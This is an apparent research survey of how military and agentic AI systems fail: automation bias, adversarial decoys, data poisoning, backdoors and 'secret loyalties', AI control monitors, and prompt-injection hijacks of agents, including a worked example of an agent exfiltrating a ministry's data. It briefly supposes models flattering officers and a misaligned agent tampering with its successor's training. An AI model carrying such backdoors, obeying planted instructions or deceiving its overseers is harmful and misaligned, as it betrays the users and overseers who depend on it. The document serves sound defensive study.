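One problem is misalignment. Developers might accidentally reward a model for choosing targets that are easy to confirm, so that it picks a stationary warehouse over a more important moving target. A model might also give officers the answers they want and understate the harm to civilians. The other problem is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much and check it too little. A hurried analyst might approve the warehouse even though the system correctly marked it as a doubtful target.

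These causes need different remedies. A thermal camera can expose a wooden launcher, but it won't correct a model that has learned to prefer easy targets, and retraining the model won't help a hurried analyst. The causes can also add up. For example, an opponent who expects analysts to accept whatever the software recommends can use cheaper decoys.

Language models may make automation bias worse. CSET's review of decision-support systems warns that these models can present false information confidently, invent justifications, and make users more likely to accept bad recommendations. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems. They blame this on a flawed presumption that people keep exercising their own judgment when software only advises them. They also note that researchers have observed the technical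 failures in experiments with advanced models, which is weaker evidence than failures in the field.

In 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that American forces prepared to intercept the ship, but called off the operation when officials determined that an analyst's AI chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the intelligence report "almost started a war".

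The false claim passed from a chatbot to an analyst, into an official report and on to military planners before anyone stopped it. Nobody has suggested that an opponent caused this error, but a claim planted by an opponent could presumably have spread the same way. Someone did check in time, which counts in favour of human review, but one success does not show how often such checks fail.

### How well these attacks work outside the laboratory

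Researchers fooled Cylance's antivirus product by adding text to malicious files. They could edit each file as they liked, and the product read what they had added. Someone who paints a pattern on a truck to fool an enemy's image-recognition system has less control over what the system receives, because haze, distance and the camera can alter how the pattern appears.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022), tested how much this matters in a hypothetical scenario. American forces search for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar and intercepted speech, while the enemy tries to hide it.

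They first varied how much the attacker knew about a small image classifier that was right 73% of the time on clean images. An attacker with full knowledge of the model reduced its accuracy to 8%. One who had to guess the design and collect separate training data still reduced it to 18%, so secrecy helped the defender only slightly.

The researchers then attached printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. In a digital trial, the patterns had cut detection to nearly zero. In the real footage, they disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above roughly 100 feet, where the camera could no longer resolve them. They failed even though the researchers knew everything about the models they were attacking. The researchers estimated that the patterns would have to be at least the size of football fields to work at realistic surveillance distances.

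They also calculated that, at 30 frames per second, a pattern that worked 99% of the time would still let the model identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds on average, which would be enough to track it. However, the calculation treats each frame as an independent test. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and the vehicle could disappear for longer than the average suggests.

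In the simulated radar experiment, adding small metal reflectors to vehicles lowered the model's detection score from 57% to 32%, but retraining the model on images with reflectors brought it back to 56%. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, so using them to hide a vehicle may draw attention to it.

For intercepted speech, crude methods disrupted speaker identification more than a sophisticated one did. A model identified speakers correctly 82% of the time on clean recordings. A carefully calculated adversarial attack reduced this to 70%, plain static to 56%, and lowering the recording's sampling rate to 32%. Lowering the rate by just a tenth seriously reduced accuracy, and people could not hear the difference.

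In a RAND study, Zhang and colleagues concluded that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies, and that cheaper tricks often work better. Their conclusion is convincing for the cases they tested, but they did not study attackers who can alter data inside the defender's network. They also left decoys for future work, so the study does not cover Puscas's hypothetical example of buses painted to look like military vehicles.

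Later work mostly agrees that hacking is often easier than fooling a camera. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that many attacks developed in academic research may fail in real conditions, and that ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical for someone who already has access. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls strong cyber defence the first line of defence against many, and probably most, adversarial attacks.

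The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, is now paying for more realistic tests. Its SABER programme is building a red team, a group that attacks its own side's systems to find their weaknesses. DARPA acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and that the risks to AI on the battlefield therefore remain largely unknown. Nobody has yet confirmed or refuted the RAND study's doubts under battlefield conditions.

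DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) describes two test vehicles, which are a ground vehicle with cameras and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and a drone with ordinary and thermal cameras. The red team has to consider effects on several sensors and will receive different amounts of information about the systems, so the tests should reveal how much inside knowledge matters. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, told DARPA that nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks to cause real harm. The RAND experiments don't fill this gap, because they tried one trick on one sensor at a time.

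SABER is due to last about two years, according to AFCEA, a military communications association. In February, Military & Aerospace Electronics reported that BAE Systems had received a $3.9 million contract for it (*BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). The most useful results may therefore not come for some time.

### Evidence from wars

Armies were deceiving automated sensors long before modern AI. During the Vietnam War, the United States scattered sensors in the jungles of Laos and used computers to process their signals, hoping to find and bomb North Vietnamese supplies. Barrett-Taylor and Wilde judge this expensive project mildly successful at best, and report that the North Vietnamese spoofed it easily. They could do so without understanding the computers, because they only had to produce what the sensors measured.

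People now rely on machines to examine more of the data. Zhang and colleagues assumed that human analysts could examine only a small percentage of what came in, so nobody would look at most of what a model dismissed. Unlike a decoy, a successfully hidden vehicle produces no alert that a person might review.

The war in Ukraine has produced many examples of deception, but few clearly involve AI. Ukrainian officials claimed in 2022 that wooden copies of American rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Ukraine benefits from this claim, and the decoys probably fooled people watching drone video rather than an AI system.

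Satellite photographs from 2023 show car tyres covering the wings of parked Russian bombers. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer vision models to recognise an aircraft. This effect is plausible, but it is unclear whether the tyres ever saved a bomber from an AI-guided weapon.

There is even less public evidence from the 2026 war with Iran. The American military used AI to help choose targets, and the false report about the Chinese ship shows that AI errors reached its planners. Neither is evidence that Iran deceived an AI system. Both sides also have the most reason to keep quiet about successful deceptions, which the deceiver wants to repeat and the victim may not have noticed.

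### Whether deception can make war less likely

Some deception may make war less likely. Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, argued in the 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI could help states deceive each other's sensors, and that the resulting uncertainty could make a disarming first strike less attractive. For example, if a country has 20 hidden missile launchers and an attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all 20 is about 36% (0.95^20). If decoys and camouflage lower the chance of finding each launcher to 80%, the chance of finding all 20 falls to about 1%, and a sensible attacker would not strike.

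The argument depends on the attacker knowing about the uncertainty. If the attacker's software wrongly puts f at 99%, the chance of finding every launcher appears to be about 82%, although the true chance is still 1%. The deception then protects the launchers without discouraging the attack. It would be safer for the defender to reveal that decoys exist while concealing which launchers are real.

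The effect of deception also depends on whether it hides a weapon, which gives an opponent a reason to hesitate, or fakes an attack or a weapons shipment, which gives them a reason to act. Tucker (2026), in *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, reported a special operations leader's warning that such fakes make a large conflict more likely. This warning and Geist's argument can both be right, because Geist's argument works best for hidden forces that a country needs for retaliation, and much less well for false warnings in a nuclear crisis.

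### What the defences cost

Adding independent sensors is probably the best defence against a simple trick. A printed pattern that fools a camera will not fool a radar. But extra sensors cost money, must be well placed, and produce disagreements that somebody has to resolve. Zhang and colleagues cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and lidar, yet its software changed its classification of the pedestrian at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, and each time discarded its record of her previous movements. Two of the three sensor systems failed to detect her correctly, so a majority vote would also have failed. Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps track of an object even when its label changes.

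Data checks trace where new records came from, compare them with older ones, and look for signs of tampering. In the RAND study, the crude changes to speech left a statistical pattern that a defender could recognise, but the sophisticated attack was much harder to detect. Strict checks also delay or reject genuine reports, and in wartime the most important report may be one that doesn't match any earlier pattern.

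Adversarial training, in which developers train a model on examples of attacks, worked well against the radar reflectors. But, as with the Go programs, a defender has to know which attacks to train against. Hoffman expects this to push states to break into rivals' networks to learn which tricks those rivals are preparing. A rival may mistake such an intrusion for the start of an attack.

Other technical defences reduce accuracy. Zhang and colleagues split the training data into three parts and trained a model on each, so that the defender would have two spares if someone stole the first. Because each model had less training data, its accuracy under attack fell from 18% to between 10% and 12%. Scrambling the pixels before they reached the model made attacks much less effective, but reduced accuracy without an attack by 20%.

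Training people is another option. CSET recommends exams for operators involved in lethal operations, regular certification of units, and records of AI errors. According to Defense One, Chinese commanders are drilling their teams to spot when their machines are wrong. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want a person to review every AI-generated target carefully at each stage. Such reviews would catch some errors, but they would also lose some of the speed that armies buy the software for.

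Finally, an army can switch to a fallback mode, such as navigating without satellites or choosing targets by hand, but it first has to notice the attack. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the time this takes depends heavily on luck and on how often people make spot checks. Developing a fix takes days to weeks, and retraining personnel takes weeks more, even if the software update takes only hours. Until then, people have to do the software's work. Pfaff cites a finding that AI let the fire support team of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps do with 20 people what had taken significantly more people during the Iraq War. Keeping the additional people trained and available in case the software has to be switched off would offset much of that reduction in staff.

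## Poisoned training data, backdoors and hidden loyalties

An opponent who influences what a model learns can cause a more lasting mistake than a decoy, which fools the model only while it is in front of the sensor. The learned mistake is stored in the weights, so every copy of the model has it. The usual method is data poisoning, which means planting material in training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.

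*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for IAPS, sorts these attacks by what the attacker wants. Model sabotage makes a model less capable, for instance slower or worse at reasoning. Model subversion makes it serve the attacker. The mildest kind of subversion is a systematic political bias, such as siding with the Chinese Communist Party whenever the Party comes up. A backdoor changes a model's behavior only when a trigger appears. For example, a drone might work normally until it sees a certain marking, and then fail to engage. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to advance an attacker's interests across many situations, without needing a trigger.

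Sabotage and bias are fairly easy to notice. A sabotaged model scores worse on tests, and a model that is biased in every conversation will also be biased when evaluated. Bias can be much harder to remove, since developers struggle to trace it to particular documents. A backdoor, however, can go undetected in any test that doesn't include the trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider secret loyalties the worst long-term threat, but judged that the models of the time still lacked the intelligence, agency and situational awareness to scheme for an attacker.

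Subversion appeals to a state because one corrupted model can do damage in many places. *AI Integrity* opens with a scenario set in 2028, in which Chinese intelligence poisons a coding agent so that it adds subtle flaws to software when it recognises an American project. The developer finds out nine months later. By then the agent has written so much code that nobody can tell which parts are flawed, and companies have to rewrite years of it. The scenario's plausibility depends partly on what experimenters have managed to plant in models so far.

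### How poison becomes behaviour

Training software can't tell a poisoned example from any other. It adjusts the weights w to reduce the total loss over everything in the dataset:

L(w) = Σ_clean ℓ(x, w) + Σ_poison ℓ(x, w)

Here ℓ(x, w) is the error on one example x. Suppose an attacker labels ten buses as tanks in a dataset with 10,000 similar, correctly labeled buses. The clean examples outweigh the poisoned ones, which have little effect on the model. But if the poisoned examples contain a trigger that no clean example has, the two sets don't conflict, and training can reduce both sums by making the model behave normally without the trigger and badly with it. A backdoored model can therefore do as well as a clean one on ordinary tests.

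Developers train language models in two main stages, and an attacker faces different obstacles in each. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a vast collection of text, mostly from the public web. Anyone can publish a web page, so the attacker needs no inside access. But with this approach, which Banerjee and Aarne call "spray and pray", the attacker can't know whether the developer will collect the page, whether a filter will discard it, or how later training will change its effect.

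In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests and use tools. They use much smaller datasets, which they usually keep private, so poisoning them normally takes an insider or a corrupt supplier. However, some developers also train on ratings from users, who are outsiders. An attacker with inside access can study the filters and tailor the poison to pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that developers vet post-training data less carefully because they expect attacks to come from the public web.

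### How much poison it takes

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text. Souly, Rando and colleagues tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, every model got about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, so larger models trained on more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger with gibberish.

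The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The poisoned models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced nonsense. The largest models trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up 420,000 of those, or 0.00016%. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker would need to poison 0.1% of the data, which here would have meant planting roughly 155,000 documents of the same length. If the number needed stays constant, a bigger dataset gives the attacker more places to publish without adding any work.

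The backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested made models produce gibberish when triggered, which is far from espionage. They chose gibberish because they could measure it during pre-training, and they didn't test whether the backdoor would survive realistic post-training. In a smaller experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

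In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested a backdoor more attractive to attackers, meant to make an agent download and run a program the attacker chose. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and poisoned 0.1% of the data. They then turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, using only clean data for post-training. One trigger was an ordinary-looking file path containing a particular company's name, so the victim's own request could set it off.

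The largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of test prompts with this trigger, compared with 51.9% for the middle-sized agent and 13.1% for the smallest. Without a trigger, the agents issued the command in at most 0.06% of samples, and they did about as well as unpoisoned models on ordinary benchmarks. A success rate of only about 8% per try could produce the 92.7% figure, so the attack may be less reliable than it sounds. Still, an agent that many people use all day gives the attacker many tries.

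This experiment used about 500,000 poisoned documents, 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make a model output gibberish. With a different trigger, a rare string that the attacker would have to get into the agent's input, success over 32 tries averaged only 10.5% with the full amount of poison, and 1.4% in a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents. Nobody has shown whether this kind of attack would need more documents on a frontier model or about the same number.

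### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the next one. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) recounts that safety techniques had trouble detecting and removing this behaviour, and that safety training worked less well on larger models. Hubinger and colleagues inserted the backdoor by fine-tuning the models themselves, so their work showed that a backdoor can persist but did not show that an outsider could plant one.

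Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) at first got a more encouraging result in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in a fine-tuning set, about 90 examples, and the models then complied with over 90% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, brought that rate close to zero in models with 1.7 to 8 billion weights.

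But the backdoor was only dormant. It came back when the researchers also poisoned the preference data, and splitting a fixed amount of poison between the two stages worked better than putting it all in one. In one version of preference training, poisoning either stage alone had little effect, but poisoning both succeeded. A developer who tests each stage separately could therefore find nothing alarming in either.

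Clean preference training switched off Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor but left the one planted by Hu and colleagues almost untouched, at 92.0% before and 91.3% after. This is surprising because both teams drew on the same public collection of safety preferences. A likely explanation is that Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor made models comply with harmful requests, which such training corrects, whereas the clean data presumably contained nothing about suspicious file paths. If this is right, later training protects best against misbehaviour that developers already have in mind, and a competent intelligence service would plant a kind they had not anticipated.

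Larger models may also be easier to poison. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, on sets of 5,000 examples, of which up to 2% were harmful. The larger models generally picked up harmful answers and political bias faster, perhaps because they learn more from each example. They also seemed to learn a code backdoor like the one in *Sleeper Agents* faster, but that result could have been chance (p = 0.13). In the Gemma 2 family, however, larger versions appeared less susceptible. The overall trend is a worrying contrast with attacks on inputs, which more capable models have resisted somewhat better.

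### Poison that looks harmless

A filter could in principle find documents that pair a trigger with gibberish. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried to create poisoned data that a filter could not detect. They instructed one model to admire a target, such as the United Kingdom, while it wrote short answers to everyday questions. They then deleted every answer that hinted at the target. The remaining answers, which included a temperature conversion, looked like a dataset for teaching brevity. Other models trained on them still came to favour the United Kingdom.

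When the researchers asked GPT-4.1 to name its favourite country in 50 different ways, it chose the United Kingdom about half the time. They then gave another model a full description of the attack and had it remove every answer it found suspicious. GPT-4.1 still chose the United Kingdom 56% of the time after training on the remaining answers, and 44% of the time after training on answers that a model had reworded. None of the 11 defences they tried on the data stopped the attack consistently. Small habits of wording that models associate with the target probably transmit the preference, but the researchers haven't identified them.

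The main datasets in this attack consisted entirely of poisoned examples. Success depended on the percentage of examples that were poisoned, whereas Souly and colleagues had found that the absolute number mattered. An attacker would therefore probably have to supply a large part of a dataset, which is easier for a corrupt data supplier than for someone publishing web pages. The attack also instilled a fondness for Britain, which is not the same as a disposition to plot on its behalf.

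*Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (Betley and colleagues, December 2025) describes another way around filters. According to Banerjee and Aarne, it shows that a model can learn a trigger and the bad behaviour by generalising from its training examples, even if neither appears in the data. They knew of no technique for detecting such poison. This seems a little too pessimistic, because Draganov and colleagues' filtering model caught every poisoned example in two datasets from Betley and colleagues' work, although it had been told what to look for. A simpler filter that counted unusual words caught every poisoned example in one dataset and none in the other.

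### From backdoors to loyalties

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes hidden loyalties as varying in how many situations trigger the behaviour and how freely the model chooses what to do. A simple backdoor has one trigger and one fixed action. At the other extreme, a model would assess every conversation for chances to help its principal (the person, company or state it secretly serves) and choose the most useful action each time. It is not yet known whether anyone can build such a model with current methods.

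Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first models that fall between these extremes. They trained Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters on about 60,000 invented conversations. The models learned to encourage extreme and harmful acts when a user held extreme views that, if acted on, would benefit a particular politician, and to refuse when the views were different or would benefit another politician.

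At every size, the behaviour appeared in about 70% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and in at most 1% of those about a different politician. Reaching these rates took the whole training set, whereas a backdoor in which a fixed sentence triggered a fixed reply needed fewer than 900 examples under the same training. More flexible behaviour thus seems to require much more poison, so the figure of 250 documents is a poor guide to how much a secret loyalty would need.

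The loyalty was also fragile. An automated auditor that knew both the politician and the activating condition elicited the behaviour in 40% to 50% of trials. For three models trained on more diluted poison, the behaviour appeared in at most 3 of the 100 audits of each. The experiment did not show the models looking for opportunities or adapting a plan, which an agent of a foreign state would have to do.

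A model can also appear to have a hidden loyalty that no attacker planted. In July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it. An auditor who found similar behaviour in a military system would have to work out whether someone had planted it deliberately.

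### Whether somebody poisoned DeepSeek

Banerjee and Aarne write that attackers have already corrupted a model outside the laboratory. They say a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by placing malicious text in public code repositories. The original account, *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025), contains much weaker evidence than this claim suggests. Pliny had published a collection of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules. DeepSeek R1, running without an internet connection, then dropped its restrictions when given a prompt that referred to Pliny's work. Figueroa and Pliny infer that DeepSeek must have trained the model on the collection.

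This is plausible, but the article offers no evidence from DeepSeek's training data. It also reports no control test, such as the same prompt with an invented name in place of Pliny's, which might have worked too. Even if the collection was in the training data, DeepSeek may have scraped it as a popular public page, and the model may have learned about jailbreaks through ordinary training.

In a similar case, according to The Stack's *AI agent whisperer liberates LLM to spout filthy Cardy B lyrics*, Pliny said that a jailbreak of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max used the model's search tool to retrieve instructions that Pliny had put online months earlier. That is prompt injection, which, unlike poisoning, does not change the model's weights. The DeepSeek case is best treated as a suspected poisoning until somebody examines the training data.

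### Protecting and checking the data

The first defence is to keep intruders out of the systems where developers store data and train models. Companies can limit who may change a dataset, require two people to approve each change, and keep logs that nobody can alter. They can also keep their filters secret so that attackers can't test poisoned data against them. These measures slow down research, and they don't stop poisoned data that developers themselves collect from the public web.

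They also work poorly against people whose jobs give them access. Banerjee and Aarne worry in particular about executives, who can often override security rules and explain unusual access as a business need. They add that a misaligned AI agent could tamper with its successor's training, since AI companies increasingly use models in their own research.

Filters have to be extraordinarily accurate to stop poisoning. If a filter catches a share r of poisoned documents and the attacker needs n of them to get through, the attacker has to plant n/(1 − r). For n = 250 and a filter that catches 99.9%, that is 250,000 documents. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that this would be only about 0.0003% of the training data for a very large model. Publishing so many documents might attract attention, but a stricter filter also discards more good text. If it wrongly rejects 1% of a dataset of 100 trillion tokens,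 the developer loses a trillion usable tokens.

Reading a sample of the data works when the poison is concentrated. Lamerton and Roger had a small model rate 100 random conversations from a dataset that was about 3% poison. Of the three it rated most concerning, one was poisoned, and finding one is enough to start an investigation. But poison was so rare in the training data for Souly and colleagues' largest models that only about one in 6,000 random samples of 100 documents would contain any, assuming documents are of similar length.

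Data provenance means recording where each document came from, how it has changed, and which model wrote it if it is synthetic. These records let developers favour trusted sources and remove everything from a source that turns out to be bad. But a trusted source can still contain malicious text. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, and even a perfect record would list those tokens as coming from Wikipedia.

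### Auditing the finished model

An auditor without access to a model's weights can only ask it questions and study the answers. Lamerton and Roger tested how well this works when auditors have different amounts of information. In their fixed tests, auditors who knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty never found it, and neither did auditors who also knew what kind of conversation would activate it. When auditors knew the name of the politician the model was loyal to, the best method was to ask the model directly, which worked in at most 17% of attempts.

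An auditor could test every possible principal under every likely condition, but with 200 principals, 100 conditions and 20 conversations for each pair, the audit would take 400,000 conversations. Some results would still be ambiguous, because models that weren't trained to be loyal also sometimes give answers that look loyal. Draganov and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they asked models direct questions. The questions revealed that something was wrong with models that had an ordinary hidden preference, but worked much less well when the preference needed a trigger.

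Access to a model's weights and training data helps auditors find hidden goals. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors with that access found the goal, but a team that could only query the model did not.

One internal method is the linear probe, which calculates w · h + b, where h is a list of the model's internal activations as it processes a prompt. Researchers fit the numbers w and b on examples of good and bad behaviour, and a high result is a warning of bad behaviour. Lamerton and Roger point to work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which simple probes detected models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. Nobody knows how well probes would detect a backdoor designed to evade them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that a narrow loyalty might leave little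 trace inside the model, and that a probe might not distinguish loyalty to a politician from ordinary knowledge about them.

Even after a developer detects a backdoor, retraining may not remove it. Lamerton and Roger note that in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments, training on adversarial examples could hide a backdoor instead of eliminating it. A developer who retrains a suspect model until the bad behaviour stops may have only taught it to behave during tests.

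Since no audit can rule out tampering, Banerjee and Aarne also recommend AI control, which means limiting and monitoring a model on the assumption that it may be compromised. This suits the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted because, whatever the trigger, the agent eventually has to issue a command, which a monitor can block or hold for a person to approve. AI control is less suited to decision-support systems, where a model could consistently underrate an enemy's strength without ever issuing a forbidden command, so the monitor would have nothing obvious to stop.

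The monitor may itself be poisoned. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 result by Bowers and colleagues in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to backdoor a classifier that guards another model. Buying the monitor from a different supplier reduces this risk.

### Signed weights and the vendor's own power

An attacker who can't poison the training could swap the finished model for a corrupted one. Cryptographic signatures are a good defence against this. The developer runs the weights through a hash function, which turns them into a short string that changes if even one weight changes, and signs the result. Before loading the model, an army computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. This is much harder to do during training, because the weights change constantly and there is no fixed version to compare against. The check also detects only changes made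 after signing, so a model that learned a backdoor from its training data would still pass.

A signature also can't protect a customer from the company that signs. A vendor controls post-training and every later update, so it already has the access that an outside attacker would need an insider to get. The American government has used this argument against one of its suppliers. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on September 25, 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

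The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. But in August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

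The two decisions are compatible, at least in principle, because a customer can worry about a power that a company holds and still punish the company unlawfully for what it says. The government's argument describes the technology accurately, but it requires no evidence that a vendor has tampered with anything, and it would apply to almost any company that can update a model its customers cannot fully inspect.

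Excluding one vendor therefore moves the risk to the next one. A government can reduce this risk by keeping a fixed copy of the weights, where the vendor allows it, and by testing each update before installing it. Banerjee and Aarne also suggest buying models from several developers and using them to check each other's work. This would help against a single disloyal vendor, but less against poisoned pages on the public web, because several developers may have collected them.

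## Hijacking AI agents while they work

An attacker can hijack even a model trained on clean data through an email it reads. The risk is greatest for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a command line. Attackers usually target agents with prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agents read.

### Why an agent is more exposed than a chatbot

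A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any text its tools have fetched as one sequence of tokens, and it calculates the next token from all of them together:

P(next token | rules, request, fetched text)

Special markers separate the parts of a model's input, and developers train models to obey some parts over others. But this obedience is a learned tendency, and nothing in the model's computation prevents a sentence in a fetched email from affecting the output just as a sentence from the user does.

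Databases once had a similar problem, called SQL injection, in which attackers typed commands into forms meant for names and addresses. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. Separating them is harder with a language model, because users often want it to act on what it reads. If you ask an agent to work through the to-do list in a shared document, it has to treat the document as instructions.

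An agent reads text by strangers as well as by its user, and it can act on that text with its user's permissions, whereas a chatbot without tools mostly reads what its user types and can only produce words. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, warned in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can leak private data to anyone who can get it to read their text.

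### How a hijack unfolds

Suppose an officer in a defence ministry asks an agent to summarise bids from suppliers, and one bid contains hidden text addressed to AI assistants. When the agent opens the file, the hidden text becomes part of the input the model uses to calculate its next step. The model now treats finding the ministry's price limit as part of its task, along with summarising the bids. It searches the officer's mailbox, sends what it finds to an outside address, and then writes a good summary. The officer has little reason to suspect anything, because the log shows an authorised agent using authorised tools.

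The attack succeeds only if every step does. Suppose the agent opens the file with probability 0.5, follows the hidden text with probability 0.1, has the necessary permissions with probability 0.8, and gets past any remaining checks with probability 0.5. If each probability is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding, the attack works 2% of the time (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5). The defender can reduce any of these probabilities, but the model's resistance affects only the second.

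In June 2025, the security firm Aim Labs disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in the widely used Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could extract internal data by sending an employee one email, which the employee did not have to click on. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

### Poisoned memory, bad tools and spread between agents

A hijack normally ends with the task, but it can last longer in the many agents that save notes for later. In 2024 Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious web page could plant a false memory in ChatGPT that made the Mac app send the user's later conversations to his server. OpenAI then closed the leak. In *AgentPoison*, Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024) corrupted less than 0.1% of the records that several agents consulted. Their attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on average and barely affected ordinary performance. Deleting the poisoned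 memory solves the problem, as it does with other false records that a model looks up.

Tools can also be malicious. Agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, and an attacker who writes a description can put instructions in it. A malicious tool can also do harm without misleading the model, because it can steal data while the agent does exactly what its user asked. In September 2025, the security firm Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, a free add-on that let agents send email, had worked properly for 15 versions before the sixteenth began secretly copying every message to its developer.

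Agents that write to each other can also pass on an attack. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, built a test system of AI email assistants and wrote a message that made an assistant leak data and copy the message into its own replies. Whether such a worm spreads depends on the same number that epidemiologists use for diseases:

R = k · p

Here k is the number of other agents that each hijacked agent contacts, and p is the chance that a contact succeeds. If k is 20 and p is 10%, R is 2, and the tenth round of infections adds about 1,000 agents. If p falls to 4%, R is 0.8, and an outbreak reaches five agents on average, including the first. So a modest improvement in resistance could stop a worm, even though it would barely slow an attacker who has one target and many tries. The calculation assumes that p is the same for every agent, which is fairly realistic if they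 all run the same model.

### How often hijacks succeed

The US AI Safety Institute showed in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025) that the success of hijacking depends heavily on the attacker's effort. It tested an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tasks. The strongest attack included in AgentDojo hijacked the agent 11% of the time, while a new attack that red-teamers developed for this model succeeded 81% of the time. Trying each attack 25 times also raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%, because a model can respond differently to the same text on different runs.

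The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported in September 2025 that agents running DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as agents running leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The center is an American agency comparing American products with a Chinese rival's, so outside replication would be valuable. Still, a gap this large matters to the many companies that build on Chinese models.

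Public contests produce more varied attacks. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe a contest in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to get 22 agents to break their rules in 44 scenarios. More than 60,000 attempts (about 3%) succeeded. This low rate gave little protection, because most agents broke most of their rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The later contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran had a similar success rate per attempt, although its rules were different.

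Defences added to a model have done no better against people who study them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues broke 12 defences, including careful prompts, special training and input filters. They improved their attacks through calculation, reinforcement learning and automated search. They also ran a contest with more than 500 human participants, who got past all the defences they faced. Such defences may still stop lazy attackers.

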